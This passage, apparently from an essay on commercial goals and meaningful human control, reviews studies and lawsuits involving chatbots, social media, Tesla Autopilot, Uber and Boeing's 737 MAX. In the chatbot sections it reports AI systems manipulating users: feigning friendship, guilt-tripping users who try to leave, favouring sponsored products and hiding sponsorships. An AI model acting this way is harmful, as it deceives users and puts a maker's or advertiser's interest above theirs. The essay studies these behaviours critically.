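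The episode also shows that approval has much the same weakness as session length. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, object to training on "next-turn approval", meaning how much a user likes the next answer. When people ask a chatbot about their relationships or a hard decision, what they want to hear often differs from what would help them, and people trust a mentor partly because the mentor is willing to disappoint them.

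### Friendliness and brand loyalty

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts designed to provoke six manipulative habits in 14 models from across the industry, all released in 2023 and 2024. Three of the tested models also judged all the answers, and human experts checked the accuracy of their judgments.

One category in the study, "user retention", meant trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. It appeared in 77% of the relevant conversations on average, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. "Brand bias", or making the maker's own products look better than competitors' products, appeared in 29%, but the rate varied widely, with 64% for GPT-4 and 1% for Mistral 7B.

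Kran and colleagues conclude that some companies explicitly design their models to favour their own products, but their results contain no information about what the companies intended. Mistral 7B scored 93% on retention, yet anyone can download it and run it on their own computer, in which case Mistral earns nothing from a longer chat. So the friendliness probably comes, at least in part, from training on human conversation and human approval, as well as from prompts that invited it.

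Brand bias fits a commercial explanation better, since it is harder to see why user approval would make a model prefer its own maker. But a model may also have had more training on its maker's products than on others. *DarkBench* therefore shows a correlation between companies and their models' habits, but does not establish a motive. The researchers could not test the hidden instructions that companies add to their commercial chatbots, where one would expect to find a deliberate policy.

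### When users try to leave

Makers of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, have a more direct interest in long conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps reply when users say goodbye. A language model played the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges it sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's reply.

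On five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving. Some implied that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer, and others hinted at a secret or described the chatbot grabbing the user's arm. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose alongside profit.

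The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. In the experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the neutral one did.

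Curiosity explained the longer stays after the teaser, and anger explained some of the additional messages. Enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite, and one told the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". An app that counted every message as engagement would include these attempts to leave.

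The experiment shows that such replies raise engagement, but not that a company wrote them or trained its model for that purpose. The comparison between apps suggests a commercial aim, because the five apps that earn more when people use them longer manipulated users, while Flourish, a wellness app, did not. However, Flourish also has a different purpose from the rest, not just a differently organised maker. Among the other five, the rate of manipulation does not closely follow the business model either. Chai carries advertisements and had the lowest rate, while Replika had none and its rate was more than twice as high. Some of the apps also host characters that users created, and a possessive character may be what its creator wanted. The evidence for a commercial aim is therefore still a correlation, though a stronger one than in *DarkBench* because the apps' makers profit directly from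 the behaviour.

The tactic's long-term benefit to the makers is also uncertain. In a final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app, speak badly of it and hold the company legally liable. This resembles the inconsistent-preferences model, in which a platform can keep raising engagement until the user quits.

### Chatbots that carry advertising

Advertising creates a more open conflict because a third party pays to sway the user's decision. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue from them within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

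In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how 23 models handle such a conflict. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant and was told that certain airlines paid the company a commission. It was also advised, but not required, to give those airlines priority. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

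On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Many of them therefore gave some weight to what the user could afford, even while serving the company. But a model that resisted the sponsor in one respect could still behave badly in another. In one test, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose a sponsorship 98% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiment with twelve models and added instructions that a user might give. The most effective instruction cut sponsored recommendations to zero in two OpenAI models and by a factor of 47 across ten open-source ones. The models could evidently still respond to the user's reasons, but only if the user knew to guard against sponsored recommendations.

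Most people do not notice when the maker's goal departs from what they want. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored".

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
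|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but the instruction to persuade had a large effect. Labelling led to a small reduction that was not statistically significant.

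These experiments come closest to varying only the business interest, which outsiders cannot do to a real company. Both chose the sponsored products at random, so neither the products' qualities nor the participants' tastes can explain the pattern. They show that a commercial aim written into a chatbot's instructions can control what it recommends. Because the researchers invented the sponsors, the experiments do not show whether any company gives its chatbot such instructions.

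The book experiment also raises a problem for revealed preference. If other books had been randomly chosen for sponsorship, many participants would have "revealed" a preference for those instead. Yet they were not obviously worse off. After choosing, they could trade their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot persuaded kept theirs about as often as the rest. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. Chatbot users were also more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, though no more confident that the book suited them.

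### When the same change serves both

A company can have commercial reasons to improve a product even when the product carries advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of a chatbot company that sells both subscriptions and advertisements, gives the example of a product comparison. A more capable chatbot better identifies what the user needs, which improves the answer and helps the company find a suitable advertisement. Both effects give the company a reason to provide good service, although it may still reduce the benefit to users by favouring a sponsor's less suitable product.

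A chatbot can carry advertising without becoming much less competent. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include advertisements in their answers lowered their scores on certain standard tests by only about 2%. But those tests measure problem solving, and a model that solves problems well can still recommend the wrong flight.

De Freitas and others found in earlier work that talking to a companion app can also reduce loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. A lonely person who comes back every evening may be getting what she wants, and the maker benefits too. The manipulative farewell, however, keeps her there for a few more minutes after she has decided to leave.

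In such cases engagement is a fair measure of what users want, and a system that follows the maker's goal also follows the users' reasons. But the maker's goal and the users' reasons are still different explanations of what the system does. If better-matched advertisements stopped making money, the company would lose one of its reasons to understand the user, and whether the service stayed as good would depend on how strong its other reason was.

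### What juries have decided

Courts can order companies to produce internal evidence that researchers never see. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of a 20-year-old woman who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and by YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). One day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million.

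In June, the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal too. Meta says that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a company can be negligent without putting profit first, as the well-meaning platform in the inconsistent-preferences model might be. The punitive damages suggest that the jury thought the companies' conduct was worse than negligent, because California law reserves such damages for malice, oppression or fraud. But the award is not a finding that revenue was the reason for any particular feature.

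US law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so the plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on design, above all on autoplay and endless feeds. The defence repeatedly objected that they were straying into content. Kleinberg and colleagues give some reason to think that design and content are hard to separate. In their model, the effect of a feature such as autoplay depends on what it plays next, just as automatically refilling a bowl is harmless if the bowl contains salad.

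Two later trials against Meta ended in settlements. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The agreement cut short a federal trial at which the jury had expected to hear from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In October Meta settled with a teenager in the middle of another trial over addictive design, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported. Neither settlement is a finding about why Meta built its products as it did.

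## Liability and sales: makers' goals in cars and aircraft

Makers also care who pays when a product injures someone. A driver-assistance system will sometimes make mistakes, and its maker can reduce its own costs from them by improving the system, restricting it to roads where it works well, or making the driver liable. Making the driver liable is often the cheapest option, but it does nothing to prevent crashes.

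### When one party knows and another answers

Most cars that can steer themselves have Level 2 automation, which means the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road and be ready to take over. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how such a car can fail the tracing condition because knowledge and responsibility fall to different people. The maker knows where the system fails, and perhaps also how badly people supervise a machine that rarely needs them, but it gets buyers to accept terms that make them responsible for accidents. The driver knows she will take the blame but overestimates the car's abilities or her own ability to retake control in time. Makers often put such terms in their contracts, according to *Are Programmers in or out of Control*, although practice varies.

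A contract cannot settle who is morally responsible, however. Tracing depends on whether someone is in a position to understand that others may *legitimately* blame them. An engineer who knows that a system overlooks crossing lorries, and that drivers stop watching, is in that position whatever the buyer signed. But the contract can change whom victims sue and how much the maker expects to pay, so it can weaken the maker's incentive to prevent crashes even if the maker's moral responsibility stays the same.

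Such a clause also does not prove that the maker wanted to escape liability. A Level 2 system needs human supervision, and the driver is the obvious person to provide it.

Some evidence suggests that drivers misjudge these systems. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 testers of Tesla's more advanced "Full Self-Driving" software. They found 26 remarks about feeling safe while the car braked, and in seven of these the car had not braked as the driver wanted. Some drivers felt safe because they could quickly take over, but that confidence may be misplaced. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that people become less vigilant and react more slowly when they only monitor a machine.

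### Tesla's Autopilot

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was travelling in a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, with the car's Level 2 system, Autopilot, switched on. A lorry crossed the road ahead. The car's sensors did not recognise it, neither the car nor Brown braked, and the crash killed him. According to EHS Today (2017), Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, and Brown had held the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Tesla argued in its defence that the car had behaved as its limited abilities allowed and that Brown had ignored several warnings to take the wheel.

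Mecacci and Santoni de Sio agree that the car responded to Brown's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had pressed the brake in time. But he also had a more distal reason, to arrive safely, which conflicted with his intention to leave the driving to the car. The car failed to respond to this distal reason because it did not detect the lorry and had not detected earlier that Brown was in no state to intervene. A better system would have slowed down and stopped at the roadside after he ignored the warnings, and this additional automation would have given him more control over his journey.

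They also doubt that he was fully responsible, because he may have had no training in supervising such a car and the name "Autopilot" may have misled him about his role.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. Tesla's owner's manual told drivers to use Autopilot on highways and limited-access roads, which have no crossing traffic. The road near Williston had junctions and private driveways. The NTSB found that the software did not restrict Autopilot to particular classes of road, so Tesla was relying on drivers to follow the manual.

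The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its own investigation of the crash in 2017 without identifying a defect trend. By then Tesla had added "strikeouts", which switch Autopilot off when a driver ignores repeated warnings. In April 2024, after a second investigation that covered 956 crashes, NHTSA concluded that Tesla's weak system for keeping drivers engaged did not suit Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities", and that this mismatch had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. In 78 incidents, drivers had at least five seconds to react and did not, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. Tesla had issued a recall to strengthen the warnings, and The Washington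 Times (2024) reported that NHTSA would investigate whether the recall had worked.

A jury considered the same two weaknesses in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. He was also pressing the accelerator. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her friend Dillon Angulo.

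According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge allowed the jury to consider two design defects, that Autopilot worked on roads it could not handle and that it did too little to ensure that drivers paid attention. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car, including one on the day of the crash. Each strikeout locked him out of Autopilot only until he shifted into park and back into drive. An expert for the plaintiffs thought that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, but Tesla dismissed this as speculation.

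In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla has to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Marquette Law School, 2025). In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

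These findings establish that Tesla knew Autopilot was suitable only for certain roads and did not enforce that limit, but they do not establish why. One possible reason is that a system that works almost anywhere and rarely locks drivers out is easier to sell. Tesla's marketing fits this explanation. In a 2016 video, which was later revealed to be staged, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. But Tesla may also have believed that Autopilot made ordinary roads safer, even with imperfect supervision. The punitive damages do not show which explanation is correct, because Florida law allows them for gross negligence as well as for intentional misconduct.

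Since 2017 General Motors had sold a Level 2 system, Super Cruise, that worked only on mapped, divided highways and used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road. Tesla could have made a similar choice, so technology was not the only obstacle. General Motors did, however, offer Super Cruise on just one Cadillac model at first.

### When the maker has to answer

A maker profits from wider use of its system whenever the extra revenue exceeds its own share of the harm, however large the total harm is. Suppose, with invented figures, that allowing a system on ordinary roads earns the maker an extra $300 per car, and that the additional crashes cause $1,000 of harm per car. If the maker pays for a tenth of the harm, it gains $200 per car and has a reason to allow the system there. If it pays for all of the harm, it loses $700 per car and has a reason to restrict the system, or to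 improve it until the harm falls below $300.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 increases the maker's share of responsibility for cars that the government authorises as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to travel legally, and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver would, without anyone monitoring it. A company, normally the maker, must take responsibility for how the car drives. Prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", for speeding or dangerous driving that occurs while the system is in control. She must still take over if the car gives her proper notice, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

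Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation, but the company does not simply inherit the driver's criminal liability. It commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims and can then try to recover the money from the maker. The 2024 Act also forbids marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car drives itself. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

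Under these rules, the party that knows the system best is also responsible for it, so the Act gives makers a reason to make self-driving cars safer. But the rules apply only to authorised cars, so the Act also gives makers a reason to sell very capable systems as driver assistance, which avoids the new duties and keeps the driver responsible.

Both incentives seem to have affected Drive Pilot, which Mercedes-Benz began to sell in Germany in 2022. It was a Level 3 system, so drivers could take their eyes off the road until the car alerted them to take over. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while driving. German law still makes a car's keeper liable to victims regardless of fault, so the promise was narrower than some headlines implied.

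Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways, in daylight and good weather, and at first only in traffic moving at up to 60 km/h. The cars had duplicate steering and braking systems, and a camera watched the driver. If the driver did not respond to a request to take over, the car stopped with its hazard lights on and called for help. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought the Tesla should have done much the same in 2016.

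The international regulation for such systems also required driver monitoring and an automatic stop, and it originally set the same 60 km/h limit, so these precautions are not clear evidence that Mercedes feared liability. The restriction to daylight and good weather could reflect technical limits, fear of liability or both. In January 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because demand was modest and production costs were high. The company shifted its focus to a more capable Level 2 system that works in many more places but keeps the driver responsible. Handelsblatt did not cite liability as the reason, though the duplicate hardware that made Drive Pilot expensive was part of what let drivers look away.

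Fear of liability can thus serve the public as well as the firm. A maker that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to prevent them even if its managers care only about money. It may also spend more on research. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that higher liability costs were associated with more innovation in American manufacturing up to a point, but with less innovation where the costs were very high.

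Business groups think the Benavides verdict goes beyond that point. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they argue that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety technology without three others: software that confines Autopilot to suitable roads, a camera that monitors the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. None of these was standard in 2019, and the last could have made cars brake for threats that did not exist. The groups warn that makers will stop adding features if courts treat every new one as a reason to demand more.

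The groups have an obvious interest in lower damages, but the argument has some force. Suppose the system in the calculation above also prevented $1,500 of harm per car. The public would then gain $500 per car from its use on ordinary roads. A maker that had to pay for every crash the system caused would still switch it off there, because it would receive no credit for the crashes the system prevented. Buyers may pay something for the added safety, but pedestrians who benefit from it pay nothing. The argument is weaker against the Benavides verdict, because Tesla could have kept Autopilot and confined it to suitable roads by enforcing its own manual.

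Makers' liability also depends on lawmakers, whom companies can try to persuade. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its supporters can reintroduce it, according to Electrek.

### Uber's delay before braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's report on the crash (2019) reconstructed the last seconds:

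| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The system keeps changing its classification, to "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and the system sounds an alarm and starts to slow the car |
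| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", and told investigators that it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car only slowed gradually. Uber was relying on the operator to handle emergencies, but she had been looking at her phone.

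The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Uber said that the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the rest. The technical problem was real, but after the crash Uber had a strong enough reason to solve it. It changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on, and it also removed the delay.

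The NTSB blamed the operator's inattention and, as contributing factors, Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It did not find that Uber had introduced the delay to make money. The New York Times did report within days of the crash, partly from internal documents, that the team was under pressure to start a driverless service by the end of the year. Its managers also wanted to give the new chief executive a "glitch-free ride" in April. The delay would have served this aim by reducing hard braking for objects such as plastic bags, but it would also have made people in the cars behind safer, so the commercial motive remains an inference.

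Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Responsibility again fell on the operator, who could see the least of how the system worked and who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Boeing's promise about pilot training

The commercial aim behind Boeing's 737 MAX is much better documented. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing responded the following year with the MAX, an update of a design from the 1960s. Its larger engines, placed further forward, changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that moved the tail to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each plane activated MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while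 the pilots tried to raise it. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

According to the final report on the 737 MAX, which the Democratic majority of the US House transportation committee published in September 2020, one of Boeing's main aims was that pilots who already flew the older 737 should need no simulator training for the new one. Such training is expensive for airlines, and in 2011 Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if regulators required simulator training.

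Internal records link this aim to what Boeing said about MCAS. In June 2013 employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Around the same time, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but the FAA staff responsible for training did not know this. In 2017 the same pilot wrote of a requirement for simulator training that "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

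In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year, so it is easier to attribute the commercial aim to Boeing than to attribute the deception to him.

The records show that the aim of saving money on training influenced how much pilots knew about MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS in a simulator, and he judged the result to be catastrophic. Boeing knew this, but the airline pilots who would have to respond to such an activation did not know that MCAS existed. The records do not show that Boeing created MCAS to save money on training, since the aircraft also had to meet the FAA's handling standards. Nor do they establish why Boeing let the software depend on one sensor. An engineer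 complained internally that cost and the possible effect on training had led managers to reject a system that might have detected false readings, but this is one person's account.

The split between knowledge and responsibility was therefore wider than in Tesla's case, since Tesla at least told drivers what Autopilot could not do. It was also harder to say whose interests Boeing was neglecting, because its customers, the airlines, also wanted to avoid simulator training. The airlines did not know what harm the lack of training would cause, just as Volkswagen's buyers had not known what the company was sacrificing for their convenience.

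### Cars people approve of and cars they would buy

Sometimes the buyer does understand the trade-off, and the harm falls on society. For *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys in 2015, asking 1,928 Americans about self-driving cars that cannot avoid a crash. For instance, a car might have to either hit ten pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger.

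In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But approval of such a car did not make people want to own one. In two later surveys, participants rated how likely they were to buy various cars on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Car on offer | Median likelihood of buying |
|---|---|
| Protects its passengers at all costs | 50 |
| Minimises the number of deaths | 19 |
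| Self-driving car without government regulation | 59 |
| Self-driving car that the law requires to minimise deaths | 21 |

People would like others to drive cars that minimise deaths, but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers. A maker that wants to sell cars therefore has a reason to build the protective kind. This commercial goal fits the buyer's reasons but conflicts with what most people, including the buyer, think a car should do. Regulation could require cars to minimise deaths, but Bonnefon and his co-authors warned that this might put people off self-driving cars. If these cars prevent many ordinary crashes, slower sales could lead to more deaths than the rule would prevent.

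Later studies suggest that the gap depends on how researchers pose the question. Tripat Gill, in *Blame It on the Self-Driving Car* (2020), found that people considered it more acceptable to harm a pedestrian to protect themselves when a self-driving car was in control than when they were driving. Rose Martin, Petko Kusev and Paul van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), asked participants to consider a crash from both the passenger's and the pedestrian's position. They were more willing to buy a car that minimises deaths, which reduced the conflict. The *Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) collected almost 40 million decisions from around the world and confirmed a strong preference for saving more people, but it included no question about what people would buy.

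What people say they would want in an imaginary crash is weak evidence of what they would do when buying a car, and no maker is known to have programmed a car to make this choice. Mercedes came close to announcing such a policy in October 2016, when Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager there, told Car and Driver that if a car could be certain of saving one person, it should "save the one in the car". He gave a technical reason, that what happens to the others after a swerve is much less certain, but the policy would also have suited customers. Mercedes soon said that the magazine had misquoted him and that neither programmers nor cars may weigh one life against another.

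The market for ordinary cars offers better evidence. Heavy vehicles tend to protect the people inside them and endanger others on the road. In *Pounds That Kill* (2014), the economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death in the struck vehicle by 47%. Buyers have chosen large vehicles for decades, and makers have supplied them. A self-driving car could shift risk in the same way without facing a dramatic choice, for example by keeping a little further from lorries and passing a little closer to cyclists.

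## Whether commercial goals deserve a level of their own

A carmaker that sells heavy vehicles, or a chatbot company that takes commissions, has aims distinct from those of its customers and the public. The proximity scale, which orders reasons from momentary intentions to social norms, has no obvious place for these aims. Later versions of the scale include designers, but treat them more as people who serve the public than as employees of a business.

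### Designers and policymakers in one entry

*Automated Vehicles*, a white paper by Calvert, Johnsen and George for carmakers, road authorities and regulators, turns the scale into a two-row diagram. The upper row lists reasons, from values and norms at the distal end, through plans, to intentions at the proximal end. The lower row lists the people who exercise control, from society at the distal end, through a new entry, "Designers, policymakers", to drivers and passengers at the proximal end. The longer paper behind the white paper, *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023), explains that the new entry is meant to clarify these agents' place in the system.

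The entry groups engineers at a private firm with officials in a ministry. The white paper justifies this on the grounds that the reasons designers build into a car "will largely reflect" what society and regulators find acceptable. For example, if a car's sensors work poorly in twilight, driving at that hour conflicts with the human reason not to harm people. The designers can restrict automated driving to daylight, and the law can support them by forbidding it at other times. In the longer paper, the reasons that designers try to capture "directly descend" from society and government, through social pressure, policy or legislation.

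This account works fairly well for the reasons that designers adopt from other people, and tolerably for their technical judgements, but it does not fit commercial goals. A manufacturer might lift the daylight restriction because buyers want to drive home from work in winter, even if neither the sensors nor the law had changed. Commercial goals can also shape the law, as when companies lobby for limits on their liability.

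The shared entry for "designers, policymakers" makes conflicts between firms and governments hard to see. The emissions software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did what its designers intended, and it defeated the limits that policymakers had set. An engineer who used the diagram as a checklist could tick the entry because the cars tracked the designers' reasons, and never notice that they failed to track the policymakers' reasons. The two groups also answer to different people. Voters can remove a government that sets bad emission limits, whereas a carmaker's managers answer mainly to its owners.

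Calvert and his co-authors sum up the designers' task in a formula:

Reasons(system) → Reasons(human) + *b*

The reasons built into the system should be as close as possible to human reasons, plus a safety buffer *b* where needed, such as extra time for the driver to take over or a request to confirm a manoeuvre. This formula has no term for the maker's own interest. If we add one, *c*, anyone who compares the car's behaviour with what people want will observe only the total, *b* + *c*. For example, the maker could include a request to confirm a manoeuvre as a precaution or so that it can later blame the driver, and under the original formula either would count as part of the safety buffer.

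However, little in the framework depends on the shared entry. A second diagram in the white paper shows vehicle designers, government and society separately, and the longer paper names designers and government as the two groups best placed to improve control. Calvert and colleagues also concede that the exact position of some components on the scale is open to discussion, and say it is not critical. The white paper asks readers to work out exactly who the designers and governments are.

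Other authors differ in how they group the holders of reasons. George and colleagues list manufacturers separately from the government, regulators and the driver. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) groups "designers, legislators, or decision-makers" as the human will behind a system.

An analysis can separate designers from lawmakers and still leave out commercial goals. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, reports interviews with 18 experts, six of them from industry, about what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. Their answers fell into thirteen categories, such as safety, fairness, efficiency, comfort and compliance with rules. Suryana lists designers separately from lawmakers and connects them, for instance, with smoother driving that saves fuel. None of the categories is commercial,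 although one of the experts worked in business development. The nearest is "acceptance", which concerns whether passengers trust the technology enough to adopt it.

This is weak evidence that commercial goals don't matter. The interviewer asked what vehicles *should* consider and which moral aspects they should take into account, so the manufacturer's profit margin would have been an odd answer. We can learn from the interviews which reasons experts regard as good ones, but little about which reasons actually shape the cars.

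### The case for a separate level

None of these works argues for a commercial level, but the cases of Netflix, Volkswagen and the sponsored flights suggest an argument:

1. Commercial goals have a distinct holder, the maker, who is neither the user nor a public authority.
2. They have a distinct effect. If a commercial goal changed while everyone else's reasons and the available technology stayed the same, the system's behaviour could change.
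3. They can conflict with reasons on both sides, with users' intentions and plans as well as with laws and social norms.
4. Distinguishing them helps to explain what a system does and to decide who is responsible for it.
5. Reasons with these four features deserve a level of their own on the proximity scale.
6. Commercial goals therefore deserve such a level.

Given the third premise, it would be a mistake to merge makers with either adjacent level. Merging them with lawmakers would remove the conflict over Volkswagen's emissions from the diagram, and merging them with users would remove the conflict over autoplay.

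Each of the first four premises invites an objection.

Commercial goals don't need their own level just because designers and manufacturers hold them, since the scale orders reasons rather than the people who have them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention agents only as the typical holders of certain kinds of reasons. One driver can have reasons along most of the scale, from braking now to getting home safely, and a driver and a government can share the aim of preventing crashes. In Suryana's analysis, road users appear at every layer from the normative to the operational.

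The objection is correct about the scale, but it also shows that the scale leaves out whose reasons a system follows. The theory needs this information because tracking concerns the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) suggest how to specify it in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They imagine an AI secretary that answers messages and arranges meetings for the head of a research group. It should track the reasons she has because of her roles, such as her commitment to mentoring as a supervisor and her duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution. Her roles determine whose reasons these are, however general the reasons may be.

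The secretary example in Baum and colleagues shows why the maker needs a separate entry, though they do not discuss the maker themselves. They draw on principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation, which assumes that the person who does the work has interests of their own. They drop this assumption for AI agents and worry instead about software whose dispositions diverge from what its user wants. But the assumption is relevant again when the software has a commercial maker. The maker might earn a commission on the restaurants the secretary books, and that interest comes from none of the user's roles.

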